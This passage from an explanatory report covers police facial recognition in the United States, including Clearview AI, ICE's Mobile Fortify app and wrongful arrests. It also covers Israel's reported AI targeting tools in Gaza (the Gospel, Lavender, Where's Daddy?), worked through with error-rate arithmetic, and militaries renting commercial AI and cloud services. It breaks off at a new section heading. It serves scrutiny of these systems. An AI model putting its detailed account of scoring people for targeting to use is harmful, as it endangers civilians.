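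*The Perpetual Line-Up*, a 2016 report by researchers at Georgetown University's law school, found that at least 26 states let police search licence and identity-card photographs or request such searches. The researchers estimated that police face recognition networks covered about half of American adults, or 117 million people. Most of these people had never committed a crime, whereas earlier police databases of fingerprints and DNA had consisted mainly of people the police had arrested.

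This is a clear case of what Koops calls function creep. The photographs stayed where they were and the software did the same calculation, but a check for fraud became a permanent way for police to search for suspects. Legislators in many states had never voted on the change.

### Photographs posted online

Clearview AI, a New York company founded in 2017, copied photographs from public web pages instead of relying on licensing offices. Its sources included Facebook, YouTube and the payment service Venmo. It converted the faces into lists of numbers, and a police officer who uploads a picture gets back similar faces with links to the pages where they appeared. In January 2020, Kashmir Hill of *The New York Times* revealed that the company had about three billion images. Clearview said that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using its product in the previous year. By 2024 it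 was advertising more than 50 billion images.

The websites had not agreed to this, and Facebook, Google and Twitter demanded that Clearview stop. Their terms generally forbade automated copying but, like DJI's contracts, did little to stop someone willing to ignore them. Neither the companies nor the people in the photographs, many of whom had not posted the pictures themselves, could take the copies back.

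Clearview can supply the name of a stranger, whereas a search engine finds pages about a person whose name the user already knows. Clearview's founder, Hoan Ton-That, has compared the company to Google, arguing that it too searches only public material. Data regulators in France, Greece and Italy each fined the company €20 million in 2022, the Italian one partly for breach of purpose limitation, and the Dutch regulator added €30.5 million in 2024. The fines are hard to collect because Clearview has no office in the European Union and disputes the regulators' authority over it.

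In 2022, Clearview settled a case in Illinois, which has a strict law on biometric data, by agreeing not to sell its database to most private businesses anywhere in the United States. It also agreed to stop serving Illinois police for five years. Federal agencies could still buy access, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people inside the country, signed a new contract with Clearview in September 2025.

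### Research papers and patents

Universities and companies supplied methods and data for facial recognition. In 2016 Microsoft researchers released MS-Celeb-1M for academic use. It contained about 10 million photographs of some 100,000 people, including journalists and activists as well as film stars. The *Financial Times* reported in 2019 that its users included SenseTime and Megvii, Chinese companies that supplied surveillance systems to police. Microsoft withdrew the collection that year, but people who had copies kept sharing them.

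In *The Surveillance AI Pipeline*, a 2023 preprint of a study that *Nature* published in 2025, Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues tried to trace the route from research to surveillance on a much larger scale. They collected the papers presented between 1990 and 2020 at the leading conference on computer vision, the branch of AI that interprets images, and the patents that cited those papers. This gave them more than 19,000 papers and 23,000 patents. A program marked a patent as related to surveillance if it contained at least one word from a list of indicators.

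More than 11,000 patents met that test. Among papers cited by patents, the share cited by at least one surveillance patent rose from 50 percent in the 1990s to 79 percent in the 2010s, and the number of such papers grew more than fivefold. Kalluri and colleagues also found that for most universities, companies and countries whose papers had led to patents, the majority of those papers had led to surveillance patents.

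Because a list of words can't show what a technology does, the researchers also read 100 papers and 100 patents and coded them by hand. They report that 90 percent extracted data about humans, though the categories they list add up to 176 of the 200 documents, or 88 percent. In 136 documents the target was human bodies or body parts, and the body parts were most often faces. Only two documents dealt solely with non-human data. These results rely on the writers' and inventors' descriptions of their own work, not on guesses about hidden uses.

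Patents are weak evidence of use, however. A company can patent an invention and never build it, and applicants or patent examiners may cite a paper as background without anyone having used its method. Inventors who want broad legal protection also have a reason to list every possible application, including security. The definition of surveillance is wide too, covering any gathering of data that someone could connect to a person, and the hand-coded categories include images of roads and offices. Software that stops a car from hitting pedestrians has to detect human bodies, but few people would call that surveillance.

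The study shows that surveillance is an ordinary, openly stated application of computer vision research. It can't show how many police forces use a given paper's method or how many people that method has harmed.

### From the airport to the street

The main current case in the United States is Mobile Fortify, a phone app that federal immigration officers use to identify people they stop. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) adopted face matching at airports and border crossings because Congress had required the government to record who enters and leaves the country. CBP and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) are both part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

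ICE gained access through CBP's systems. An officer photographs somebody with an app, which sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service. If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingertips and search a separate DHS fingerprint database. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE Launches New Facial Recognition App to Identify People* summarises the February 2025 DHS privacy document that describes this process. The app began operating on 20 May 2025, according to DHS AI Explorer, a website that reproduces the department's inventory of AI systems. The public learned of it a month later from a leaked email in which ICE told its officers to use it on "people whose identity ICE officers do not know."

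*Mobile Fortify* (2026), a guide by the immigrant-rights group Just Futures Law, lists passports, visa applications, airport cameras and programmes such as Global Entry and TSA PreCheck among the likely sources of the photographs. People who joined these programmes to get through airport queues faster had no obvious reason to expect that their photographs would be used in street searches.

Estimates of the collection's size vary because they count different things. 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition App of 200 Million Images*, which draws on user manuals, puts it at 200 million images and describes links to State Department, FBI and state records. Bloomberg News' *DHS Face-Scanning App Pulls From 1.2 Billion‑Image Database* (2026) reaches 1.2 billion by counting everything in the databases behind the app. Being able to retrieve records from a linked database doesn't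 mean the app can search every face in it, and Just Futures Law notes that the app may not be able to match photographs from all the databases.

By January 2026 officers had used the app more than 100,000 times, according to a lawsuit by Illinois and Chicago cited in Vanderbilt Law School's *Eyes Everywhere*. That works out at over 400 scans a day since its launch, though the total doesn't show how many scans produced a match or how many matches were correct. *Eyes Everywhere* adds that ICE had previously limited face recognition to ports of entry and investigations of child sexual exploitation, but records that Georgetown researchers obtained in 2019 showed that ICE had asked several states to search their licence photographs.

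The rules on consent and retention changed when the technology moved from airports into policing. Under CBP's published rules for airport checks, US citizens could decline to be photographed, and the agency would delete citizens' photographs within 12 hours. Nobody can decline a scan by Mobile Fortify, and DHS keeps the new photograph for 15 years, even if the person is a citizen and the scan finds no match.

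### Errors and the government's defence

During an immigration raid in Oregon in 2025, officers scanned a detained woman with ICE's facial recognition app and got two different names, both wrong, according to a CBP official's testimony reported in 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*. ICE had told members of Congress that a result from the app was a "definitive" determination of immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. But the two results contradicted each other, so at least one had to be wrong even before anyone established who she was.

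One case is not enough to estimate an error rate. The Japanese company NEC, which supplies the matching software, has been among the best performers in NIST's tests, so the algorithm itself may be good. Mistakes are more likely to come from poor photographs, the huge size of the collection being searched, and officers who treat a search result as proof. DHS's own inventory, as reproduced by DHS AI Explorer, lists testing before deployment as still "in-progress" for an app that officers were already using, and it states that ICE did not test or evaluate the underlying models. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that DHS had also not yet developed a fail-safe to reduce the risk of significant harm.

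These errors may be more common for some races than others. *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026) describes how agents used the app during an operation in Minnesota that led to about 4,000 arrests, and argues that black migrants face more scans and worse accuracy. Its evidence on accuracy includes *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study that tested whether software could tell men from women, not whether it could match faces. NIST's findings better support the concern about accuracy, but they don't include the app's error rate for any group.

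DHS says the app is subject to "formal privacy oversight" and "strict limits" on access, use and retention, but has declined to confirm or deny what its officers can do. There is a reasonable case for such a tool, because officers have to establish who somebody is before deciding whether to detain them, and a correct match might free in seconds a citizen who would otherwise spend hours in custody. That benefit depends on officers accepting other evidence when the match is wrong, and ICE's statement about birth certificates suggests they may not.

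DHS had stricter rules until recently. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric visual surveillance dragnet* describes a 2023 directive that set department-wide requirements for face recognition, including tests for bias, and barred officers from acting on a match alone. According to a *WIRED* investigation that the Immigration Policy Tracking Project summarises, DHS removed its department-wide limits and dismantled its central privacy reviews before it approved Mobile Fortify.

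### Local police and the courts

ICE then extended the app to local police. It planned to offer a version to the more than 1,000 state and local agencies that have agreements to help enforce immigration law, according to an internal document reported by Cox (2026) in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces to Verify Immigration Status*. The software searches more than 250 million records, then gives the officer either an instruction not to detain the person on ICE's behalf or a reference code for contacting ICE, according to details quoted in Techdirt's *ICE Wants To Hand Out Its Unproven Facial Recognition Tech To Thousands Of Cops* (2026), a hostile commentary. Anderson (2026), in *Some local police have access to an ICE facial recognition app*, reported that some local officers already had access by June 2026.

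The short instruction protects privacy in one respect, because the officer doesn't see the person's whole file. It also makes it harder for the officer to notice that the file belongs to somebody else.

Illinois and Chicago sued DHS on 12 January 2026 over several practices, including the scanning policy, roving patrols and arrests without warrants, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026). They argued that the government had exceeded the powers Congress gave it and violated the Constitution's division of powers between the federal government and the states, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *State of Illinois v. Department of Homeland Security*.

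On 30 November 2026 Judge Sara Ellis dismissed the suit without deciding whether the scans are lawful. She found that the state and city lacked standing because many agents had left Illinois before the suit began and any future misconduct was speculative. According to a *Chicago Sun-Times* report quoted in *Isabel’s afternoon roundup* (Miller, 2026), she "does not condone" the government's actions and gave the plaintiffs until 1 February to file again.

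Biometric Update's *Class action challenges DHS use of facial recognition against protesters* reports on a lawsuit in Maine alleging that agents used phone tools capable of face recognition to identify people who watched and filmed immigration officers. The government first told the court that the case involved only "a few officers" acting against policy, and the judge refused an emergency order. In October 2026 the plaintiffs asked again, with internal records and testimony. They allege in their *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) that agents routinely photographed observers' faces and number plates, and that one agent's database entry led to a plaintiff and her spouse being detained at the border. The orders they want would stop agents from threatening observers or using the information against them, but would not ban the phone app.

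Just Futures Law also cites reports of people who lost their fast-track travel privileges shortly after agents scanned their faces. Timing alone doesn't prove that the scans caused the losses. If they did, a database built for travellers helped officers identify people on the street, and those encounters then affected how the people could travel.

Much about the Mobile Fortify app is still secret. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law has sued to obtain records of how officers use it, and describes the lawsuit in *Investigating ICE's Use of Mobile Fortify*.

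### Wrongful arrests and solved cases

In January 2020 Detroit police arrested Robert Williams at his home on suspicion of stealing watches from a shop. Michigan's state police had run a blurred picture from the shop's security video through facial recognition software, which matched it with his old driving-licence photograph. A security contractor who had seen the theft only on video then picked him out of a set of six photographs. Police held him for about 30 hours before it became clear that he was the wrong man.

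Asking a witness to confirm a facial recognition match adds very little evidence. The software selects faces that resemble the one in the video, so a wrong match is likely to look right to the witness too. Detectives can get independent evidence by checking something unrelated to appearance, such as where the suspect's phone was at the time.

*The Washington Post* counted at least eight such wrongful arrests in the United States by January 2025. Nearly all the people in the publicly known cases are black. The newspaper also found that 15 police departments in 12 states had arrested people after a match without independent evidence linking them to the crime. More cases have emerged since. In April 2025, New York police arrested Trevis Williams for indecent exposure after a match and kept him in jail for more than two days, although the victim had described a man about eight inches shorter.

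The true number of cases is probably higher, since police reports often leave out the facial recognition search and a defendant who never learns of it can't challenge it. Even so, the known cases are few compared with the number of searches. Clearview's founder told the BBC in 2023 that American police had run nearly a million searches on the company's system alone.

Police can point to many more successes. New York's police commissioner reported that detectives requested 7,024 searches in 2018, which produced 1,851 possible matches and 998 arrests. A Miami police chief told the BBC that his force used Clearview about 450 times a year and that it had helped to solve several murders. In one federal investigation of child sexual abuse, investigators used Clearview to find the suspect in the background of a stranger's photograph from a trade fair, and he went to prison for 35 years. Without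 a collection as large as Clearview's, they might never have found him. But not all arrests lead to convictions, and forces seldom publish how many cases they would have solved without facial recognition.

London's Metropolitan Police has published unusually full figures on its facial recognition cameras. The cameras scan people passing in the street and compare them with a watchlist of wanted people, so this is identification too. In the year to September 2025 they scanned more than three million faces and gave 2,077 alerts, of which ten were false, and police made 962 arrests. If a typical watchlist held 10,000 people, the software made about 30 billion comparisons, with one false alert for every three billion. A strict matching threshold and a short watchlist make so few false alerts possible. Eight of the ten false alerts concerned black people. Ten cases are too few to measure a bias,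 but the split is enough to justify looking for one. The figures also don't measure the effect on the millions of passers-by who were on no list, some of whom object to being scanned at all.

### What limits on police use have achieved

San Francisco banned its police from using face recognition in 2019, and more than a dozen other American cities followed. But *The Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in two of these cities, San Francisco and Austin, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them. New Orleans banned the technology in 2020, then allowed it again in 2022 for certain violent crimes if police met set conditions. Its police then went outside those conditions by receiving live alerts from a private camera network, until their chief paused the practice in 2025. Virginia also replaced a near-total ban with a set of rules after a year.

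Searches that get around a ban don't prove that bans fail, because nobody can count the searches that a ban prevented. Officers who have to ask another force to run a search probably search less often than officers with an app on their phones. A ban also prevents useful searches, and rising crime was one reason New Orleans relaxed its ban.

Rules about what police may do after a match more directly target wrongful arrests. In 2024, Detroit paid Robert Williams $300,000 and agreed that its police would no longer arrest anyone based on a match alone, or on a match followed only by a photo line-up. It also agreed to review earlier cases. Maryland passed a law the same year that limits searches to serious crimes and forbids arrests based solely on a match. These rules keep facial recognition useful for investigations and require little beyond a detective's time, but they do nothing for people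 who object to being in the database.

Suppliers have imposed limits too. In June 2020 IBM left the general face recognition business, and Amazon and Microsoft stopped selling the technology to American police. Police could still buy from Clearview, NEC and other specialist companies, so the withdrawals may have affected which companies police bought from more than whether they could run face searches.

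Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited AI systems that build face databases by indiscriminately copying images from the internet or security cameras, which is how Clearview made its collection. The Act also bans police from scanning crowds in real time, with exceptions for purposes such as finding missing people, preventing terrorist attacks and locating suspects in serious crimes. American cities cannot impose similar limits on the federal government. San Francisco's facial recognition ban applies only to the city's own departments, so an ICE officer may still scan a face there.

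## How did prediction from personal data come to be used for choosing targets in Gaza?

In Gaza, the Israeli army reportedly used software to look for militants it had not yet identified, by comparing people's phones, contacts and movements with those of known militants. Banks make the same kind of comparison to catch fraud, and advertisers to find customers. It differs from a police face search, which starts with a picture of the person being sought.

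The Israeli army built its targeting systems for military use, although it also bought American cloud and AI services. It repurposed a general method of prediction and the data people generate by using their phones, rather than a harmless product like the camera drones that the Islamic State turned into weapons. Most public knowledge of the systems comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine and its Hebrew sister publication, Local Call. The army denies much of what they said.

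### Scoring people by resemblance

Suppose a shop that sells pushchairs gives a social network a list of its 5,000 customers. The network's software works out which characteristics, called features, distinguish them from other users, such as their age or the pages they follow. It then scores every other user by resemblance to the customers, and the shop pays to show its advertisement to those with the highest scores. A bank can likewise score card payments by their resemblance to ones it knows to be fraudulent, and a police force can score people by their resemblance to those it has arrested.

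A list of this kind contains some known cases, but people who aren't on it may be cases too. A person who isn't on the shop's list, for example, may still want a pushchair. Computer scientists call learning from such a list positive-unlabelled learning. Human Rights Watch, which assessed four Israeli tools, found the method in a February 2023 presentation by the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence agency. It believes the tool he described was either Lavender, the army's reported system for scoring people, or another tool built on the same technology.

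Charles Elkan and Keith Noto published a simple version of the method in 2008. The software estimates how likely someone with certain features is to be on the list, then corrects for the members who are missing from it:

chance of being a member = chance of being on the list ÷ share of all members who are on the list

If analysts have identified one in ten members, and the software gives a man a 5 percent chance of being on their list of known members, his chance of being a member is 0.05 ÷ 0.10, or 50 percent. This correction works only if the known members are a random sample of all members, which they probably weren't in Gaza. Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, quotes a senior officer who said that Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, and those were the people the army now wanted to find. Outsiders don't know whether the army used this correction or a different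 one.

The US National Security Agency had scored phone users in this way before. In 2015 *The Intercept* published slides about the agency's SKYNET programme, which learned from the phones of a few known al-Qaeda couriers and scored 55 million phones in Pakistan by how closely their owners' calls and travel resembled the couriers'. One of the highest scores went to Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, whose work included interviewing militants. The slides don't show that anyone chose a target from these scores.

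Human Rights Watch also compares Lavender's method with those of predictive policing and software that recommends television series. Nobody has shown that the army took code or staff from either field.

### The Gospel

The Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, recommends buildings and other structures to attack. +972 Magazine's *‘A mass assassination factory’* (November 2023) drew on accounts from seven current and former members of Israel's intelligence community. They said the Gospel processes more data than tens of thousands of officers could, and that its recommendations include the homes of suspected members of Hamas and Islamic Jihad. Human Rights Watch thinks the Gospel probably uses positive-unlabelled learning too, but less information is available about it than about Lavender.

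A person looks at each target before an attack but "need not spend a lot of time" on it, according to a former officer. The target's file includes an estimate of how many civilians the attack would kill, and commanders set a general limit on that number. Under a directive called "Collateral Damage 5", for example, officers could strike any target if the estimate was five or fewer.

The army confirms that the Gospel exists. On 2 November 2023 it said that the system helps to produce targets quickly, and quoted a senior intelligence official as saying that the resulting strikes did great damage to the enemy and little to non-combatants. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff, had earlier described the army's targeting division, which was set up in 2019, has hundreds of staff and relies on AI. He said that the division generated 100 new targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, whereas the army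 had previously sometimes created 50 in a year.

Kochavi's comparison probably overstates what the software added. The army had already struck more than 5,000 targets in 51 days in 2014, five years before the division existed, according to +972 Magazine. But the pace did rise. The army attacked about 136 targets a day in 2021, and it said that it attacked 15,000 in the first 35 days of the war that began in October 2023, or about 430 a day.

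Software doesn't account for all of that increase either. Commanders had also decided to attack far more high-rise blocks and public buildings than in any earlier war. In the first five days, the army classed half its targets as "power targets", a category that covers such buildings. Intelligence sources said the army hits them mainly so that civilians will put pressure on Hamas, while the air force's chief of staff said every attack had a legitimate military target.

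### Lavender

Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers who had worked with AI targeting during the war. They said that Lavender uses mass surveillance of most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents to rate almost every one of them from 1 to 100 on how likely they are to be a militant. Officers reportedly choose the rating above which a person becomes a potential target.

The features behind the ratings are secret. Yossi Sariel, a commander of Unit 8200, described a similar "target machine" in a 2021 book without naming Lavender. His examples of suspicious features include being in a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. In a war zone, people who aren't militants also change phones and move house often.

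The army needed a long list because it had changed its rules on whom it could target. The officers told Abraham that in earlier wars it had bombed militants in their homes only if they were senior commanders, and that analysts had studied each case at length. On 7 October 2023, Hamas-led militants attacked southern Israel, killing around 1,200 people and abducting about 240. The army then made every member of Hamas's military wing a permitted target, regardless of rank. It now had to find tens of thousands of people whom analysts had never looked at.

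About two weeks into the war, according to the sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked and judged that 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. From then on, the army let officers act on Lavender's markings without examining the intelligence behind them. B., a senior officer, said he spent about 20 seconds on each person and checked only that the target was male, because the military wings of these groups have no women. Someone still had to consider the expected civilian deaths before a strike.

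B. also said that on days when the army ran out of targets, it attacked people with lower ratings. When officers defined a Hamas operative more broadly, the software began flagging police officers and civil defence workers. Another source, who had worked with Lavender's data scientists, said they had trained the software partly on data from employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, including civil defence workers. If that is right, the software learned to treat the phone habits of some public employees as signs of militancy, and it would then find the same habits in other civilians.

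### What an error rate of 10 percent means

At its peak, B. said, Lavender marked 37,000 people. If the error rate in the sample held for all of them, then:

37,000 × 10% = 3,700 people wrongly marked

This figure is rough. If the staff checked 300 people, the true error rate could easily have been from 7 to 13 percent, or about 2,600 to 4,800 people wrongly marked. The sample also doesn't show the error rate on days when officers accepted lower ratings. The people marked were not necessarily killed, and nobody outside the army knows how many of the 37,000 it attacked.

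The 10 percent is a share of the people marked. Engineers often quote the share of non-members whom a system wrongly flags, and that number looks much smaller for the same mistakes. Take an invented population of 1,000,000, of whom 30,000 belong to an armed group. A system finds 80 percent of the members and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else:

30,000 × 80% = 24,000 members flagged

970,000 × 1% = 9,700 non-members flagged

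24,000 ÷ (24,000 + 9,700) = 71% of flagged people are members

The system wrongly flags only one non-member in a hundred, yet more than a quarter of the people it flags are non-members, because non-members outnumber members by about 32 to one. Lowering the threshold increases the share of wrong names. If the system then finds 90 percent of members but flags 3 percent of non-members, it produces 27,000 correct names and 29,100 wrong ones.

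An advertiser would be happy to be right 71 percent of the time, and the 9,700 people who saw an advertisement for something they didn't want would each lose a few seconds. A bank that wrongly blocks a card soon hears from the customer, so it can correct the mistake and learn that its software made one. A man whom an army wrongly marks as a militant doesn't know about it and can't object. After the strike, there may be nobody left who could show that he wasn't one, so the people who set the threshold may never learn of the error.

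The error rate also does not count the other people in the house. Two of Abraham's sources said the army permitted the deaths of up to 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant in the first weeks. Another gave the example of one militant at home with ten other people, usually women and children. Even if Lavender had never marked the wrong man, most of the dead in such a strike would be civilians. The army denies that it approved strikes by category in this way and says it assesses the expected harm from each one.

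### Where's Daddy?

To bomb someone on the list, the air force needs to know where they are. A tool called Where's Daddy? reportedly tracks the phones of the people on the list and alerts an officer when one of them enters the family home. The officer then marks the house for bombing. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the army uses a tool with this function but could not confirm any other technical details.

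According to Abraham's sources, the army attacked people at home partly because homes were easy to find. Surveillance systems could automatically link nearly everyone in Gaza to a house, but finding people at military posts took more work. Fairly junior officers could decide whom to track. One said he had added about 1,200 people to the system on his own initiative because the number of attacks had fallen, and that in retrospect it seemed a serious decision.

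The laws of war do not forbid attacking a lawful target at home, as Human Rights Watch acknowledges. But the attacking commander must weigh the military advantage against the civilian deaths, and killing a junior fighter asleep with his family offers much less advantage than killing a brigade commander.

The alert also depends on the right person carrying the phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes happened because a militant had given his phone to his son, his older brother or another man, whom the army then bombed at home with his family. Abraham reports that at other times the army hit a house when the target was not there, because officers had not checked in real time. Human Rights Watch (2024) notes that tools based on phone location have many practical uses in daily life but are not accurate enough for military decisions. When a location error sends a delivery driver to the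 wrong house, the company can correct it without serious harm.

### The evacuation map

A mobile phone exchanges signals with nearby towers to connect calls, and software can estimate roughly where the phone is from the towers it can reach. On 13 October 2023 the Israeli army told more than a million people in northern Gaza to go south, and it followed their movement with a tool that used phone locations. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, says that the tool tracked more than a million phones and also used other surveillance data.

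It produced a map of Gaza divided into about 620 zones, coloured by how many people had left. The Washington Post's *Israel touts civilian warning system, but for Gazans, nowhere is safe* (2023) describes the control room in Beersheba, Israel, where analysts, lawyers and translators used it. Green zones had lost up to 75 percent of their residents, and blue zones held up to three times their normal population. Staff used the map and their knowledge of battle plans to tell families where to go, by leaflet, phone call and text message.

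Of the four tools, this one has the clearest protective purpose. An Israeli official told the newspaper that the evacuation orders had saved lives, and some people probably did survive because they left in time. But residents said the instructions were often vague or contradictory and sometimes sent them from one battlefield to another. The online version of the map needed an internet connection, which most residents didn't have.

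Officers told journalists that the map also helped determine what the army could do in each zone and which weapons it would use there. An official told JNS, a news agency that covers Israel, that the data went to ground, air and naval units. If the map wrongly showed a zone as empty, commanders might attack it while people were still there. Israel had cut off Gaza's electricity and bombing had damaged the phone network, so many people probably had phones that no tower could detect. A near-total communications blackout hit Gaza on the evening of the day covered by the *Post*'s account of the control room.

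In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data in the source code of the army's public evacuation website, apparently left there by mistake. The data included the surnames of the largest extended families in each zone and population figures that matched a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the army had used the data, but it resembled what journalists had described. If commanders relied on the population figures, they were estimating civilian deaths from a count made years before most of the people in it had fled.

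### Did people check the targets?

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) gave a full reply to *The Guardian*, which had received Abraham's findings before publication. The IDF said it has no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict who is one. It described Lavender as "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people the army may attack. It also said that analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law.

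This is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 presentation. According to Abraham, the officer who gave it described a tool that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said it had helped to identify Hamas missile squad commanders in 2021. He also stressed that people make the decisions. Perhaps the army means that such a tool only assists analysts and so doesn't "identify" anyone itself. In that case the two sides disagree mainly about how much work the analysts did.

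Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, support the army's account. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) reports their view that the software is used only at a very preliminary stage, before legal advisers and more senior intelligence officers examine its recommendations in a "target room". That may accurately describe the official procedure, and officers may have followed it for senior commanders while approving junior militants as targets with little scrutiny. One of Abraham's sources defended this because he thought a junior militant wasn't worth an analyst's time.

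Checking 37,000 people for 20 seconds each would take about 206 hours, which five officers could manage in a working week. If each check took an hour, a hundred analysts would need more than nine weeks. The targeting division had hundreds of staff, so it could have reviewed everyone carefully, but this would have been far slower than the process B. described.

Abraham's sources disagree about the timing. The army gave its general approval for using Lavender about two weeks into the war. But an officer called E. said that mass bombing of junior militants happened only in the first week or two and then stopped, mainly to save bombs. Another source said that the list grew to include everyone Lavender had marked only some weeks later, when ground troops entered Gaza. If E. is right, many of the early strikes on family homes came before officers could rely on Lavender alone, and Lavender accounts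 for a smaller share of the deaths than the article suggests.

On either account, the tools are decision-support systems, software that ranks, recommends or summarises while a person formally decides. Human Rights Watch agrees that none of them is an autonomous weapon, but it cites studies in which people kept trusting automated results even when other information contradicted them. An officer who has seen the software be right most of the time and has dozens more names to get through that day has little reason to look for its mistakes.

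RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, an analysis from a British defence institute, says that nobody can fully judge the reported claims unless the army opens its systems to inspection. Human Rights Watch could not establish when or where the army used each tool, or what other intelligence its officers had. It therefore concludes only that attacks that harm civilians would violate the laws of war if officers had acted on the tools' recommendations without enough scrutiny. Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak, who discuss their work in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), go further and hold that Lavender itself violates humanitarian law.

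More witnesses have since come forward in *NAZA*, a documentary that Abraham and Rachel Szor released in September 2026 and named after the army's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. According to Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026), the film uses testimony from 24 anonymous military and intelligence personnel. In *‘NAZA’* (2026), Abraham and Szor call the killing of civilians calculated and intentional.

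Grobman (2026) replies in *NAZA's allegation of a system* that the film mistakes one part of the targeting process for the whole, because estimates of civilian deaths were only one of the things commanders considered. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel*, Zlochin (2026) doubts that the witnesses knew first-hand about the decisions they describe. An intelligence officer who marks a house may not see what a lawyer or commander does next, but B. was describing his own work when he spoke of 20-second checks. The army could answer him by publishing how often its analysts rejected people the software had marked.

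### Precision or speed?

Software of this kind could in principle spare civilians. It can combine more information than an analyst can read, such as who lives in a building and whether they have left, and it doesn't get tired. OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) reports that the army said the Gospel helped it find enemy fighters and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties. B. similarly said of Lavender that he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. He said that everyone in his unit, himself included, had lost people on 7 October.

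The army reportedly used the software differently. RUSI accepts that AI could improve targeting but finds that the evidence from Gaza suggests the army used it more for speed than for accuracy. A member of the targeting division told +972 Magazine that his superiors judged staff by how many targets they produced. B. said that commanders shouted at his unit to bring them more targets. Neither man described any pressure to make the list more accurate, and lowering the threshold on slow days made it less accurate.

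The choice of weapons supports the same conclusion. Three of Abraham's sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior militants, to save expensive guided ones, and these bombs brought down the whole house. The army replied that most of its munitions are precision-guided, and that aircraft can drop unguided bombs accurately by calculating the release point. But accuracy does not protect a family whose house is the target.

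In December 2023 an Israeli official told The Washington Post that the army had killed somewhat more than 5,000 Hamas fighters out of about 15,000 dead, or roughly two civilians for each fighter. He called that ratio "more than acceptable" compared with other armies in urban battles. As with the drone figures, the ratio can't show whether the software saved lives, and the army has published no comparison with strikes that officers planned without it.

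Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that lack of time is no excuse if the army caused it. The law requires all feasible precautions, and what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but an army that adopts software in order to attack faster has created those circumstances. Human Rights Watch wants states to stop basing targeting decisions on AI until they have agreed on safeguards. This would also rule out uses that help civilians, such as a second check on whether a building is occupied. A rule requiring a minimum review time might preserve more of these uses.

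Critics of armed drones argue that more accurate strikes can still kill more people in total if there are more strikes. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel’s leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, applies this argument to targeting software. He adds that the software makes each strike look like a lawful decision.

Ben Daniel also maintains that Israel could not have killed on this scale without AI, but the story he opens with suggests that the government might have bombed just as heavily with fewer approved targets. About 48 hours into the war, according to an account in the newspaper *Yedioth Ahronoth*, Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked why the air force had struck 1,500 targets and not 5,000. The chief of staff said the army didn't have 5,000 approved targets. Netanyahu answered that he didn't care about targets and told him to bring down buildings.

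## What happened when commercial AI and cloud services were used for surveillance and war?

The Israeli army built its own targeting software, but it rented much of the storage and language software behind its intelligence work from American companies. In 2026 the United States used a commercial AI model in its war against Iran. A cloud company rents out storage, computing power and ready-made AI models on its own machines, so it can close a customer's account. Microsoft cut off part of the Israeli military, but only about three years after the reported use began. Anthropic, the US company that makes the Claude models, set limits on military use in advance, and the Pentagon blacklisted it for refusing to drop them.

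### What the Israeli army bought

*Israel's use of Microsoft and OpenAI raises questions* (Mednick, Burke and Biesecker, 2025), an Associated Press investigation, used internal company data to measure how much the Israeli army used these services. In March 2024 the army was using Microsoft's and OpenAI's AI products nearly 200 times as much as before the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023. By July 2024 the data it kept on Microsoft's servers had doubled to more than 13.6 petabytes (13.6 million gigabytes). Its use of Microsoft's computing power rose by almost two-thirds in the first two months of the war. The 200-fold increase doesn't show how much AI the army used, because it may have used very little before the war.

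The Israeli military bought OpenAI's models through Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform. OpenAI, which supplied the models to Microsoft, said it had no partnership with the Israeli military.

An Israeli intelligence officer told the reporters that the army used Azure to transcribe, translate and search phone calls, texts and voice messages gathered through mass surveillance. For example, he could search for a passage where people gave each other directions, then check it against the army's own targeting systems to find the location. An office worker searches a long document in much the same way, so this use required little or no change to the product.

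One officer had seen targeting errors based on incorrect machine translations from Arabic into Hebrew. The army says an Arabic speaker is supposed to check translations, but listening to the original call takes an extra step. OpenAI has acknowledged that Whisper, its transcription and translation model, sometimes adds words nobody said. The company data doesn't identify which OpenAI models the army used, so Whisper may not have contributed to these errors.

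The army told the Associated Press that AI tools helped it produce more targets faster, "but not at the expense of accuracy", and that they had often helped it minimise civilian casualties. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called the findings the first confirmation that armies were using commercial AI models directly in war.

### Palestinian phone calls on Azure

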